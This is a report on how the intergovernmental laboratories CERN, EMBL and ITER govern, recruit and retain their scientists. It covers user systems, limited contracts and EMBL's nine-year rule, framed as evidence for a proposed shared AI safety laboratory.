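# How CERN, ITER and EMBL recruit and keep scientists, and what their records imply for a shared AI safety laboratory

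## What an intergovernmental laboratory is and who works there

An intergovernmental laboratory is a research organization that several states create by treaty, fund together and govern through a council of their delegates. Of the three this report covers, CERN (particle physics) has hired scientists under treaty rules since 1954, EMBL (molecular biology) since 1974 and ITER (nuclear fusion) since 2007. In recent years researchers and politicians have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, often under the label "CERN for AI". One version is a shared AI safety laboratory that several states or companies would jointly staff and fund. The records of the three existing laboratories offer some evidence about whether strong researchers would work there.

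### The three laboratories

Twelve European states signed the treaty founding CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. The treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires the laboratory to do research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", take no part in military work and publish its results. CERN lies across the French-Swiss border near Geneva, and its main machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide. Slovenia became the 25th member state in June 2025. The members' contributions for 2026 total CHF 1.23 billion, divided according to national income. On CERN's published scale, Germany pays 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Estonia 0.17. At the end of 2025 CERN employed the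 equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff and a further 1,235 fellows and graduates, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, dates from 1974 and has its headquarters in Heidelberg. Its other sites are in Hamburg, Grenoble, Rome, Barcelona and Hinxton, near Cambridge, where it runs public databases of genes and proteins. More than twenty states belong to it, nearly all European, and they too pay according to national income. About a fifth of EMBL's income comes from outside grants, according to its *Group leader recruitment*, a page for prospective group leaders. The laboratory employs well over a thousand people, many of them in small groups whose leaders are in their first independent post.

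ITER is younger and has a single task. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and it took effect in 2007. They are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a very hot gas, at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. They aim to get ten times as much fusion power out of the gas as the heating systems put into it. The members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Europe bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other six about 9 per cent, mostly in finished components instead of cash. The ITER Organization had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025 and labour costs of €191 million that year, according to its *Report on Human Resources 2025*.

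### The laboratory as an employer

A national laboratory's employment contracts are governed by its country's labour law, its disputes are heard by that country's courts, and a ministry or parent agency can usually replace its head. None of this applies to a treaty organization, because its members did not want any single member to control it.

CERN's convention is the clearest model. Each member state may send two delegates to the council but has one vote, so Germany, which pays a fifth of the contributions, has the same voting power as Estonia, which pays a sixth of one per cent. The council adopts the budget by two-thirds of the states present and voting, and it decides how many staff the laboratory may have. It appoints the director-general for a fixed period by two-thirds of all the member states and can dismiss them by the same majority. The convention also gives the council the power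 to appoint staff on the director-general's recommendation, but allows it to delegate that power. According to CERN (2017), the council appoints directors and department heads, whom the director-general proposes, and the director-general appoints the rest.

The director-general and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and the member states agree not to influence them. A French engineer at CERN, for example, answers to the director-general and not to the French government.

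The council also adopts the staff rules, which set the terms of employment. A finance committee of the member states adopts the detailed regulations, normally on the director-general's proposal and after discussion in a standing committee with the staff association. Under the 2016 version of CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), a member of the personnel needs the director-general's written permission to comment publicly on how the organization functions, but not to communicate about the science. The organization owns whatever its people invent in the course of their work.

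Staff also have immunities, chiefly protection from lawsuits over what they do in their official functions. These exist for the organization's benefit rather than the individual's, so the director-general may waive them, and staff must still obey the law where they live and pay their private debts. The organization is also immune, so a national labour court will normally decline to hear an employee's case against it. Staff of all three laboratories instead take their grievances to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, after exhausting the internal appeal.

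The internal appeal therefore matters more than it would at a university. CERN changed its appeal process in the summer of 2026. Appeal and disciplinary cases now go to a panel of two CERN colleagues and a professional lawyer from outside the organization, who chairs it. Lawyers from the personnel department had represented the organization in these cases for years, and the CERN Staff Association's *Internal justice* argues that the sides are equal only if the employee has professional help too. The association will provide that help from January 2027.

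EMBL and ITER each have a council of members, a director-general and their own staff rules. Unlike EMBL, ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety and health at work under its agreement. A French regulator can therefore halt part of the project, though no national authority could block a purely internal personnel decision.

### Categories of personnel

Most of the people who do research at CERN are not its employees. Its staff rules distinguish between employed and associated personnel. Employed personnel have a contract of employment and are under the director-general's authority in everything they do for the organization. Associated personnel have only a contract of association and are under that authority in administrative matters while on the site. They normally need a home institution, which is the employer, university or funding body they belong to. The table follows this division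 and adds the lent staff who matter most at ITER. The numbers come from CERN and the ITER Organization, and the usual lengths of stay at CERN are from CERN (2021).

| Category | Who employs the person | Example | Number at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | The laboratory | An EMBL group leader on a first contract of five years | CERN: 2,575 full-time equivalents; ITER: 1,092 people |
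| Fellow or graduate | The laboratory, for a short period of professional training | A young engineer with a two- or three-year contract at CERN | CERN: 1,235 |
| User | A home university or institute | A university physicist who analyses LHC collisions | CERN: 12,639 |
| Seconded person | A home employer, which lends the person | An engineer from a national fusion institute who joins ITER as a Project Associate for at most six years | ITER: 219 Project Associates and 5 seconded staff |
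| Associate | A home institution, which grants leave | An experienced physicist who spends a year at CERN as a scientific associate | CERN: 38 scientific associates |
| Student | Usually nobody; a university enrols the person | A doctoral student with one supervisor at CERN and one at a university | CERN: 258 doctoral students |

Comparisons between laboratories or between years can mislead because staff categories differ and change. ITER includes its five seconded staff and 18 postdoctoral researchers in its total of 1,092 but leaves out the Project Associates, although some of them work in the same teams. CERN reports its staff in full-time equivalents and everyone else by headcount. In 2023 it also started a Graduate Programme that absorbed the fellowships and several smaller schemes, so part of the rise in fellows and graduates, from 900 in 2022 to 1,235 in 2025, reflects relabelling.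 The same change partly explains why CERN's project associates fell from 200 to 106 over those three years.

### What would count as evidence of quality

CERN reviews its pay and conditions every five years to make sure that it can recruit and keep staff "of the highest competence and integrity" from all its member states. The quotation is from CERN's *TREF reference documents* (TREF is the forum in which member states, management and staff discuss employment conditions). No single figure can show whether a laboratory meets that standard, and each of the six kinds of relevant evidence can be misleading.

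Applications per post are the easiest recruitment measure to collect and probably the weakest. They measure how many people would like the job, whatever their ability, and they rise when a laboratory makes it easier to apply. ITER received 3,386 applications in 2025, up from 1,850 the year before, but since 2023 it has also simplified its job requirements and widened the range of grades on offer. Those changes may explain the increase as much as a better reputation does. CERN publishes the number of people who applied, while ITER publishes the number of applications, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The number of candidates good enough to interview, and where they came from, would be more informative.

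A refused offer is more direct evidence of difficulty in recruiting, since the laboratory wanted that particular person and failed to hire them. Laboratories seldom publish refusals. ITER's annual report on its personnel covers applications, appointments, promotions and departures, but not refused offers. Even a full count would miss people who never applied because of the salary or location, and a selection committee can keep refusals low by choosing candidates who are sure to accept.

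Low turnover is hard to interpret. ITER's rate was 5.5 per cent in 2025, which could mean that staff are content. It could equally mean that an engineer who has spent ten years on the magnets of one tokamak has no comparable job to go to, or that a family with children at school in Provence will not move. ITER also calculates the rate from all departures, so a retirement or an expired contract counts the same as a resignation by an unhappy employee. Turnover would be even less informative at EMBL, where group leaders must leave after nine years at most. Only voluntary departures before the end of a contract are informative, and then mainly when the destination is known.

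Competitive grants and prizes are useful measures because outsiders award them. EMBL reports that it has hosted more than 20 grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists on the strength of their proposals, but that count covers two EU programmes, the later of which ended in 2020. Interpreting any such count requires knowing how many of the laboratory's scientists could have applied and how many did. EMBL pays for a group of four or five people from its own budget, so its group leaders need outside money less than most of their rivals at universities. Grants are almost useless for judging the engineers who keep CERN's accelerators running, since nobody expects them to win any. Prizes come late and may go to people outside the laboratory. After experiments at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, the Nobel Prize went to François Englert and Peter Higgs, theorists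 at universities in Brussels and Edinburgh.

Degrees are a poor substitute for any of this. A fifth of ITER's staff had a doctorate when they joined, which would be very low for a physics institute but is unremarkable for an organization that is mainly assembling a very large machine.

AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN's socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* reports that 95 per cent of the 982 respondents to a 2025 survey of CERN alumni said their time with CERN had helped their careers. But people who answer alumni surveys tend to be those who look back kindly, and few can know what their careers would have been otherwise. Former CERN people work in software, engineering and finance, among other fields. These jobs are some evidence of how other employers rate them, but the evidence is ambiguous. When a bank hires a physicist, it recognizes that person's talent, but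 physics also loses a researcher, perhaps because it had no permanent post to offer.

Visitors who keep their jobs elsewhere have already passed another institution's selection, and they choose to come. Experimental physicists have little choice, because there is only one LHC, so their presence shows the appeal of the machine more than that of the colleagues there. Theorists don't need an accelerator, so their visits are better evidence of whether colleagues attract scientists. According to CERN, its theory department received 220 unpaid short-term visitors in 2025, and a larger number whom it paid. Some of these visitors came for a workshop that they would have attended in another city.

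A project's results, good or bad, do not by themselves show how good its staff are. In 2025 the LHC delivered slightly more collisions than planned, which reflects well on the staff who ran it, but the scientific papers that followed were largely the work of users employed elsewhere. Work on a new tracking detector for CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments, slowed in the same year because a supplier withdrew. ITER's staff depend on parts that the members' own agencies order and deliver, and they cannot install those parts until they arrive. A delay is evidence about the staff only if it can be traced to a post that stayed empty or to a mistake by the people in charge of the work.

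## CERN: a small employed staff and many visiting users

CERN has about five users for every full-time staff member, because it mainly employs the people who build and run its machines and computing. In its personnel statistics for 2019, CERN (2020) counted 83 research physicists among 2,660 staff, about 3 per cent. Engineers and applied scientists made up 45 per cent and technicians 32 per cent. Between 2010 and 2019, CERN added 249 engineers and applied scientists but only eight research physicists.

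Nearly half of CERN's staff in 2019 worked in the three departments responsible for the accelerators and their equipment. Running the LHC itself took the equivalent of 294 full-time staff in 2025, according to CERN. In a presentation for new arrivals, CERN (2025) reported more than 4,500 contractors on its site, which is more than its staff, fellows and graduates combined.

The categories of staff and visitor overlap slightly. In 2019 visiting teams paid for the equivalent of 61 full-time staff on CERN contracts, usually because a team needed someone on site all year.

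### How a physicist becomes a user

Each large experiment at CERN is a collaboration of institutes with its own rules and an elected head, the spokesperson. CERN is one member institute among many. The institutes propose a detector, a committee of scientists reviews the proposal, and CERN decides whether to provide the beam and the space. National funding agencies then promise money and components in a written memorandum. Collaborations can form years before they record data. SHiP, an experiment that will search for very weakly interacting particles, already has 42 institutes from 18 countries, although they don't expect to record data until 2032.

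An institute that wants to join an existing experiment applies to the collaboration, whose members decide whether to admit it. Once admitted, the institute chooses which of its people will take part. CERN registers them as users, which gives them access to the site and its computers. Their institute usually pays for their travel.

On ATLAS, the largest experiment, a new member must spend about a year on a technical task that benefits the whole collaboration, such as calibrating part of the detector or maintaining software, before becoming an author. The person's name then appears on the collaboration's papers, in an alphabetical list of roughly three thousand. The institutes also share the control room shifts and the repairs.

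Visiting users do most of their analysis at their home institutions. The LHC experiments recorded 252 petabytes of data in 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A worldwide network of computing centres stores and processes the data, running about 1.5 million jobs a day. A physicist in Warsaw can therefore analyse last month's collisions from the office and go to Geneva for a few weeks when part of the detector needs work.

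The user system reaches people who would be hard for an employer to hire. At the end of 2019, CERN had 13,039 people in a personnel class made up almost entirely of users. Of these, 29 per cent were 30 or younger and 1,055 were over 65, compared with one member of staff over 65. Students are a large part of the younger group, and 3,677 doctoral students were working on CERN's experiments at the end of 2025.

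Relying on visiting users gives CERN less control over who does its research. Its director-general cannot pick the users or set their research topics, and an experiment's spokesperson cannot dismiss someone whose employer is in another country. If an institute sends a weak student, the experiment can give the student a less critical task or complain to the supervisor. The quality of the people who analyse the data therefore depends on hundreds of separate university appointments in which CERN has no say.

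### Where the users come from

CERN (2025) groups the users it had at the end of 2024 by the location of their home institute. The observers in the table are states that may attend the council's open sessions but cannot vote.

| Location of home institute | Users | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 7,704 | Italy 1,657; Germany 1,260; United Kingdom 1,029; France 856 |
| Associate member states | 602 | India 158; Türkiye 151; Brazil 141 |
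| Observers | 2,330 | United States 2,101; Japan 229 |
| Countries and institutes with cooperation agreements | 1,770 | China 472; the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, Russia, 305; Canada 203 |

Institutes outside the member states supplied 38 per cent of the users, and the United States supplied more than any member state. CERN reserves nearly all staff posts for nationals of its member and associate states, and in 2019 only 10 of its 2,660 staff had another nationality, compared with 4,353 users, or 35 per cent. Even a very good American or Chinese physicist who works at CERN is therefore almost certainly a user rather than an employee.

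This arrangement is generous to non-member countries. The member states provided 85 per cent of CERN's revenue in 2025, and that money pays to run the accelerators for all users. American agencies pay for their institutes' share of the detectors and have contributed to the accelerators, but they owe no annual contribution. The member states accept this because the visitors bring equipment and labour that the experiments would otherwise have to find elsewhere. Membership still offers advantages that user status does not, chiefly a vote in the council, access to staff jobs and a better claim on supply contracts.

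### Why a home institute lends its people

The arrangement suits universities because they give up little. A university keeps its professor, who goes on teaching and supervising students there. Its name appears on the papers, and it can use the experiment to win national grants. Most importantly, its physicists get to use an instrument that no university, and so far no single country, has built for itself. If CERN had hired the professor instead, the university would have lost all of this and might well have opposed the whole undertaking.

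A visiting physicist does not have to move house, change pension scheme or compete for one of CERN's few staff research posts. CERN salaries matter a good deal to engineers but hardly affect the physicist's decision to work there.

Travel to Geneva is expensive, and visiting users' home departments have to cover their teaching while they are away. Giving individuals credit is a harder problem. A committee considering a candidate cannot tell from a list of three thousand names what that person did, so it relies on letters from colleagues and on conference talks. The collaborations share out these talks carefully because they are one of the few public signs of an individual's contribution. A gifted student who wants quick recognition might do better in a field with small teams. Many students come anyway, which suggests that the chance to work on the questions outweighs the dilution of credit,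 at least for those who have already chosen particle physics.

CERN's theory department also has a small core and many visitors, although its visitors do not need the accelerators. In 2019 it had 22 staff and 38 fellows, and it listed 502 visiting scientists. According to CERN, the laboratory paid more than three-quarters of the department's short-term visitors in 2025, and the department ran 31 institutes, workshops and schools to give them a reason to come. Good colleagues and a programme of meetings still draw these scientists to CERN, but the laboratory bears more of the cost than it does for experimental physicists, whose own institutes pay for their visits.

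### The American physicists after 1993

In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which created a natural test of how strongly the instrument attracts scientists. The Department of Energy was building the collider in Texas, in a ring 87 kilometres around, to collide protons at nearly three times the energy planned for the LHC. The government had already spent about two billion dollars on it. Hundreds of physicists at American universities had been designing detectors for it and now had no machine.

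Many of them turned to CERN. The council approved the LHC in December 1994, and American groups joined its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, bringing designs and expertise. In December 1997 the US government agreed to contribute $531 million to the accelerator and the detectors. The United States has never become a member, but its institutes now supply a sixth of CERN's users.

American physicists moved to CERN more slowly than this outline suggests. The Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago, had the highest collision energy in the world until the LHC overtook it in late 2009. Many American physicists stayed with the Tevatron's experiments into the 2000s, and some worked on both sides of the Atlantic. They shifted their main effort to CERN as the LHC came into service. This timing is good evidence that the LHC drew them, since CERN's reputation, location and rules for visitors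 changed much less over those years than its machine did.

The figures for Japan hint at the same pattern, but less strongly. Japan runs large accelerator laboratories of its own and had 229 users at CERN at the end of 2024, while South Korea, with well under half the population, had 184. The two countries also differ in language, distance from CERN and government funding, so the comparison is weak evidence.

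The American case also shows that a user system protects visiting scientists more than laboratory staff when a project fails. University physicists lost years of work in 1993 but kept their jobs and could take their skills to another experiment. The Texas laboratory's employees, many of them accelerator engineers who had moved there for the project, lost their jobs. CERN could offer jobs to few of them, because it recruits its staff almost entirely from its member states.

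### The Russian institutes after 2022

Users' access depends on their employer, and therefore on relations between CERN and the employer's country. Russian physicists had worked at the laboratory since the 1960s. At the end of 2019 CERN had 1,129 users of Russian nationality, 9 per cent of the total, including 318 on ATLAS and 259 on CMS. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. It later chose not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024.

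The dispute affected authorship first. From March 2022 the LHC collaborations held back papers from journals because their members could not agree whether to list Russian institutes beside their scientists' names. In 2023 they agreed to keep the names but replace the institute with a general reference to a cooperation agreement with CERN. Authorship is a large part of what a home institute gets from the arrangement, so the institutes lost some of that benefit, while their scientists were still named.

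When the agreement ended, scientists still employed by a Russian institute lost their status as users, and those who lived near the laboratory lost the basis for their residence permits. Some had found posts in other countries and could continue. A month later, CERN's list of users by home institute included no Russian institutes, but it did include 305 people from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. The Joint Institute is in Russia but is an international organization with its own agreement, which the council had decided to keep. Physicists of the same nationality and similar ability could therefore be treated quite differently depending on whether they worked in Dubna or in Moscow, about two hours' drive away.

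The total number of users rose from 12,370 at the end of 2023 to 12,405 a year later and 12,639 at the end of 2025. The experiments did lose particular skills, since Russian institutes had built and maintained parts of several detectors. Their partners had to take over the work, but no experiment had to stop. A collaboration of many institutes can cope with the departure of one country's teams more easily than a laboratory with one payroll could with the sudden loss of 9 per cent of its people.

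CERN employment contracts would have given the same scientists more protection, but few of them had one. Such a contract is between the organization and the individual, so it does not end when an agreement between institutions does. The user system makes it easy for scientists to come and for a laboratory to accept them, but it also makes it easy for governments to end the relationship.

### How CERN chooses its own staff

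CERN competes with ordinary employers for its own staff and selects them through a conventional process. A department with funding for a post writes a vacancy notice, which CERN publishes. Recruiters and the department remove ineligible applications and draw up a longlist, which is cut to a shortlist after further screening. Shortlisted candidates then appear before a selection board.

Three rules in CERN's *Recruitment Policy* limit whom it can hire. Most posts are open only to member-state nationals, with an exception for some posts in experimental and theoretical physics. CERN also turns away applicants with higher qualifications than the vacancy notice requires, so a physicist with a doctorate normally cannot take a technician's job to stay near the experiments. Finally, it does not rehire former staff unless the director-general authorizes it because the market lacks the particular skill.

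In 2025 CERN advertised 213 staff vacancies and received applications from 21,255 people. It interviewed 720 of them, about one in thirty, and hired 218, nearly one in three of those interviewed. CERN credits a new careers website and its efforts to promote itself as an employer for some of its recent success in recruiting. The number of applicants rose from 18,892 the year before, but the number of vacancies grew faster, so applicants per vacancy fell from 114 to 100.

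The boards held a little over three interviews for each appointment, which suggests that they usually had a choice. This average does not show how many strong candidates they had, and it may be misleading for scarce skills such as superconducting magnets because it covers all posts.

According to its policy, CERN recruits mainly from the private sector, especially high technology, and also from young people it has trained. In 2025 its Graduate Programme took 482 of more than 18,000 applicants. Recruiting from industry makes sense for a laboratory whose staff are mainly engineers, because firms that make vacuum equipment, electronics or software train more of the people it needs than university physics departments do.

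Recruits from industry are generally young. Of the 112 staff who arrived in 2019, only ten were over 40, and the average age was just under 34. CERN evidently wants more experienced recruits, since its policy calls for special efforts to attract them. But a 45-year-old engineer with a permanent job and children at school has good reasons to hesitate, including the terms of CERN's contract.

### From a limited to an indefinite contract

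New staff start on a limited-duration contract, usually for up to five years. CERN's *Personal/Team Assistant* (2026), a vacancy notice for an office job in the technology department, offered five years, while CERN (2026) offered three for a human resources support officer. Both notices stated only that the holder "may apply for an indefinite position", subject to certain conditions. Moving to an indefinite contract is therefore a second competition, which depends on the laboratory having an indefinite post to fill as well as on the person's record.

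CERN does not publish a simple success rate for staff seeking indefinite contracts, but its figures for 2019 allow a rough estimate. Between 2010 and 2014, 854 people joined the staff. At the end of 2019, 473 staff had completed five to nine years of service, so they must have joined in that period. Of these, 281 had indefinite contracts and 192 had limited ones. About a third of the entrants had therefore secured an indefinite post by then, and the share would reach only 55 per cent even if all 192 others later did so. No one on a limited contract had completed more than seven years of service, so by that point staff had either won an indefinite post or left.

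The reasons staff left in 2019 are consistent with this. Of the 122 who left, 56 did so because their contracts expired, 39 retired, 13 left for work-related reasons and four for family reasons. The last two groups come closest to voluntary departures, and together they made up well under 1 per cent of all CERN staff.

Research physicists have the least job security at CERN. In 2019 half of them were on limited contracts, compared with about a third of engineers and technicians. Nine of the 83 physicists left that year, four when their contracts expired, three to retire and two for work-related reasons. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they suggest that CERN treats its research posts partly as a stage in a career, and keeps a larger share of the engineers and technicians who know how its machines work.

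If a laboratory finds that someone on a limited contract is mediocre, it can let the contract run out, and each departure makes room for a younger person with newer skills. But the laboratory also loses people it has spent years training, and the rule against rehiring makes the loss nearly final. Some of those who fail to get an indefinite post may be very good engineers whose speciality was well supplied that year, and CERN's statistics do not distinguish them from weak performers. The prospect of having to leave does not drive many people out early. In 2019, 11 of the 892 staff on limited contracts left for reasons connected with work.

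A physicist whose CERN contract ends can take a university post and return as a user, often on the same experiment, which softens the effect of the limited contract. Engineers usually don't have this option.

### The review of 1987

CERN's caution about indefinite contracts goes back to the mid-1980s, when the British government, looking for savings in particle physics, questioned whether to remain a member. At Britain's urging, the council set up an international panel, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam, to examine how the laboratory spent its money. The panel gave its interim findings to the council in June 1987.

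*Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*, by the journalist Turney, described a panel's findings as severely critical of the laboratory's management, accounting and personnel policies. The panel's most urgent recommendation was to freeze long-term appointments and cut the staff of 3,500 by 500 within two years. It warned that an ageing and immobile workforce would otherwise leave CERN "doomed to paralysis of an all-too-familiar kind".

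The panel reasoned that staff with indefinite contracts who expect to stay until retirement take up the budget for decades. If the laboratory hires many of them in the same period, as CERN did when it was expanding, they age together, leaving little money to hire people who know newer technology. A freeze keeps the problem from growing, and paying people to leave reduces it.

The panel wanted a younger and smaller staff, which would make CERN work better in ten years' time, but Britain, which had asked for the review, wanted a smaller bill at once. An earlier British inquiry had recommended that the country spend no more than £30 million a year at CERN, and paying staff to leave early would raise costs in the short term. Turney noted that the panel had found no cash savings that might persuade Britain to stay.

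Britain stayed, and is now the second-largest contributor. CERN's staff eventually shrank well beyond the panel's target, to 2,427 in 2010, more than a thousand fewer than in 1987. The review was not the only cause. In the 1990s CERN had to build the LHC within a tight budget, and Germany and other members successfully pressed for lower contributions, so it had strong reasons to hire few people regardless of the panel's advice. Over the same decades the number of users grew to more than twelve thousand, which allowed CERN to expand its research while its own staff shrank.

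The panel's worry about age has proved harder to settle. The share of staff on limited contracts rose from 30 per cent in 2015 to 35 per cent in 2025, so a good part of the workforce has continued to turn over. Yet the average age of the staff rose from 43.8 in 2012 to 45.4 in 2019, and the share over 50 rose from 29 per cent in 2009 to 33 per cent in 2019. The likely cause is that CERN recruited fewer people, taking on 585 new staff from 2010 to 2012 but only 462 from 2017 to 2019, while those who won an indefinite post tended to stay.

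## EMBL: research posts limited to nine years

EMBL limits almost every staff career to nine years, however good the person's work is, whereas new recruits at CERN can compete for indefinite contracts. EMBL calls this its nine-year rule or turnover model and presents it as one of its strengths.

### How the rule works for a group leader

A group leader runs a small team and chooses its research questions. EMBL hires group leaders early in their careers. It has taken candidates with one to seven years of postdoctoral research, so most are probably in their thirties when they start. A search committee interviews the candidates and recommends one to a committee of EMBL's senior scientists. The choice then goes to the Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, for endorsement.

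A group leader's first contract lasts five years, including six months of probation. The Scientific Advisory Committee then reviews their work. If the review is favourable, EMBL can extend the contract, but only until the person has spent nine years as a staff member. Otherwise, the group leader leaves after five years.

A mistake in either direction does less harm in this review than in a university's tenure decision, because EMBL's reviewers work elsewhere and can grant at most four more years. Members of a tenure committee often have to share a department with the candidate for the next twenty years. However, EMBL's review committee also endorsed the original appointment and may be slow to admit that it chose badly. There seems to be no public figure for how many group leaders fail the review, so it is hard to judge how strict the review is.

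The limit also leaves a group less time to start new projects. A doctorate takes about four years, so a leader who must leave after nine can safely accept new students only until about the fifth year. EMBL eases this problem a little by giving some former doctoral students short postdoctoral contracts to finish their projects.

Administrators work under the same limit. In 2026 EMBL advertised for a strategy officer on a three-year contract, renewable to a maximum of nine years. Its advertisement *Head of Human Resources* gave the same maximum. EMBL's roughly 260 postdoctoral researchers may stay for at most five years.

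### What EMBL offers in exchange

In return, a group leader gets independence and the resources to start quickly. EMBL pays the salaries of the group leader and a technician, and funds an average of two doctoral students and one year of a postdoctoral researcher. Each group can spend its whole operating budget on materials, travel and equipment, because EMBL pays salaries separately and charges no overheads. A new university lecturer might spend two or three years teaching and applying for grants before having a team of that size.

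The shared facilities matter more under a nine-year limit. EMBL has central units for electron and light microscopy, gene sequencing, protein analysis and several other techniques, each with its own specialists. A group pays for the materials it uses but seldom for the specialists' time. Without these units, a new leader would have to buy instruments and train people to run them, which could take a quarter of the available time. EMBL also refurbishes the new leader's laboratory, takes over existing grants where the funder allows it and may pay to move equipment and key colleagues from the previous institute.

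Group leaders can choose from many doctoral applicants. According to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 2,949 people applied to its doctoral programme that year and 49 new students started, about one for every sixty applicants. The number of applicants is a weak measure of their quality, but with so many, a group leader is unlikely to be short of good candidates.

### Who stays longer

The people who stay far longer than nine years seem to be mainly directors, heads of sites and units, and a few senior scientists whose knowledge the laboratory wants to keep. Peer Bork, who studied genomes by computer, came to EMBL on a fellowship in 1991, headed one of its research units from 2001 to 2021 and was still working there when he died in January 2026. Iain Mattaj arrived in the mid-1980s and was director-general from 2005 to the end of 2018. Rolf Apweiler, of the bioinformatics institute at Hinxton,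 and Matthias Wilmanns, a former head of the Hamburg site, both retired from EMBL in 2025.

There seems to be no public count of staff on longer contracts, but EMBL's turnover figures allow a rough check. EMBL (2022) reported that 46 group and team leaders arrived and 35 left between 2015 and 2019 (team leaders mainly run services). It had about 105 of them on average and gave their turnover as 44 per cent, which matches the 46 arrivals. The 35 departures were only a third of the average number. If all 105 had stayed for exactly nine years, about 58 would normally have left in those five years, and more if some had gone early.

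Uneven hiring in earlier years could explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that a good number of leaders stay beyond nine years, probably including many who run services or whole units. EMBL therefore has young research groups that turn over alongside a more permanent core, a less radical arrangement than the rule's name implies.

### The case for turnover

EMBL's first argument for the limit is that each departure frees a laboratory and a budget, which management can give to a newcomer in a new field without closing anything or dismissing anyone. EMBL's *People, Processes, and Places* (2023) describes the rule as a way to phase in new research themes, such as the molecular study of ecosystems. CERN had much less room for newcomers in 1987, when an outside panel urged it to freeze long-term appointments because its workforce was aging as a group.

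Turnover can also change the make-up of the staff quickly. Women were 14 per cent of the group and team leaders EMBL hired between 2011 and 2014 and 40 per cent of those it hired between 2015 and 2018. EMBL credits a coordinated recruitment effort, and turnover alone would not have produced the change. But a similar shift in hiring would have taken decades to show in the faculty of an institute that replaced its leaders only when they retired.

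The member states are mainly interested in the people who leave. EMBL's *Integrating European Life Sciences* (2023) states that a fifth of the laboratory's skilled and trained personnel leave each year and that nearly 81 per cent of them go on to work in a member state. The nine-year rule can explain only part of this turnover, because if everyone stayed for nine years, about 11 per cent would leave each year. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whose posts would be temporary at almost any institute, must account for much of the rest. The 81 per cent figure covers jobs of every kind, so it does not measure how good the people who leave are.

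Individual careers are better evidence of quality, although EMBL picks its best examples. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus shared the 1995 Nobel Prize for work on fruit-fly embryos, much of which they did in a joint laboratory at EMBL when both were in their first independent posts. They left after about three years, long before any limit could have applied. Jacques Dubochet, who won the prize in 2017 for his part in developing cryo-electron microscopy (imaging molecules in rapidly frozen water), worked in Heidelberg from 1978 to 1987 and then moved to Lausanne. These careers show that EMBL chose remarkable young scientists and gave them freedom early. They are weak evidence in favour of compulsory departure, and all three date from the laboratory's first years.

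Grants from the European Research Council (ERC) offer a broader test, since its panels rejected about seven applications in eight in those years. EMBL's group leaders won 26 under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. EMBL also reports 45 ERC grants between 2015 and 2019, evidently using a wider definition. Even the lower number is about one grant for every four group and team leaders, a total that includes team leaders who run services and would seldom apply. On this evidence, temporary posts do not keep strong young biologists away.

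EMBL would do well against other institutes in ERC grants per head even if its scientists were no better than others of their age. The ERC's two main grants for younger scientists were open only to people between two and twelve years past their doctorate, and an EMBL group leader spends most of the contract within those limits. A university department has many older members, who can apply only for the grant for established researchers. The grants can move with their holders, which makes a departing group leader more attractive to the next employer.

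Other institutes have copied the model, which is some evidence that informed outsiders think it works. EMBL has formal partnerships with institutes that follow its principles. The largest joins four institutes, in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, which have about 25 research groups and recruit and evaluate group leaders as EMBL does. EMBL concedes that national institutes can find it difficult to establish staff turnover. Many European countries restrict how long an employer can keep someone on successive temporary contracts, whereas a treaty organization writes its own staff rules.

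### The costs of leaving

The clearest drawback is lost expertise. A group that has spent eight years learning to grow an unusual organism or build a new kind of microscope breaks up just as it becomes efficient. A laboratory can survive such a loss, as EMBL did when other people there went on developing cryo-electron microscopy after Dubochet left. But Ernst Stelzer's career suggests that some work needs more than nine years. His group built the first functional light-sheet microscope, which follows living cells inside an embryo, and he spent more than twenty years at EMBL before he moved to Frankfurt.

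EMBL's services depend on accumulated knowledge more than its research groups do. The databases at Hinxton receive about 122 million requests on an average day, and their users need them to work the same way from year to year. EMBL says the posts leading such services are hard to fill, and it has started a training programme, ARISE, to produce candidates. Research institutes in general struggle to hire people who combine scientific knowledge with technical management. A time limit makes this harder, because the same candidates could take permanent jobs at a university or a company.

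The nine-year limit is hard on families in ways that grant statistics don't record. A scientist who moves to Heidelberg at 34 with a baby will have to leave when the child is about nine, probably for another city and perhaps another country. A partner may have to find work twice. EMBL offers childcare at or near its sites, family allowances and unemployment cover. Its pension scheme is meant for people who leave. EMBL tells postdoctoral researchers in its brochure that they usually receive their own and the laboratory's contributions as a lump sum when they leave. They lose no money, but they must replace for themselves the years of pension that continuous national employment would have given them.

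The offer is also much less attractive to anyone who already has a permanent post. A professor of 45 would have to give up tenure for a job that ends at 54, when moving is harder. Without figures on refused offers, outsiders can't tell how many such people EMBL has tried to hire. It seems to expect few of them to come, since it recruits young group leaders and reaches established scientists by other means. In 2023 it launched a fellowship for professors and other senior researchers on sabbatical, which had supported 15 long visits by the end of 2025. Like CERN's users, these visitors can work at the laboratory without giving up their jobs.

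### Challenges to a contract's end

According to EMBL's *How to deal with problems* (2020), a staff member who thinks that EMBL has wrongly refused an extension can appeal in writing to the director-general, who must hear an independent board's recommendation before making a final decision. The staff member can then take the case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal.

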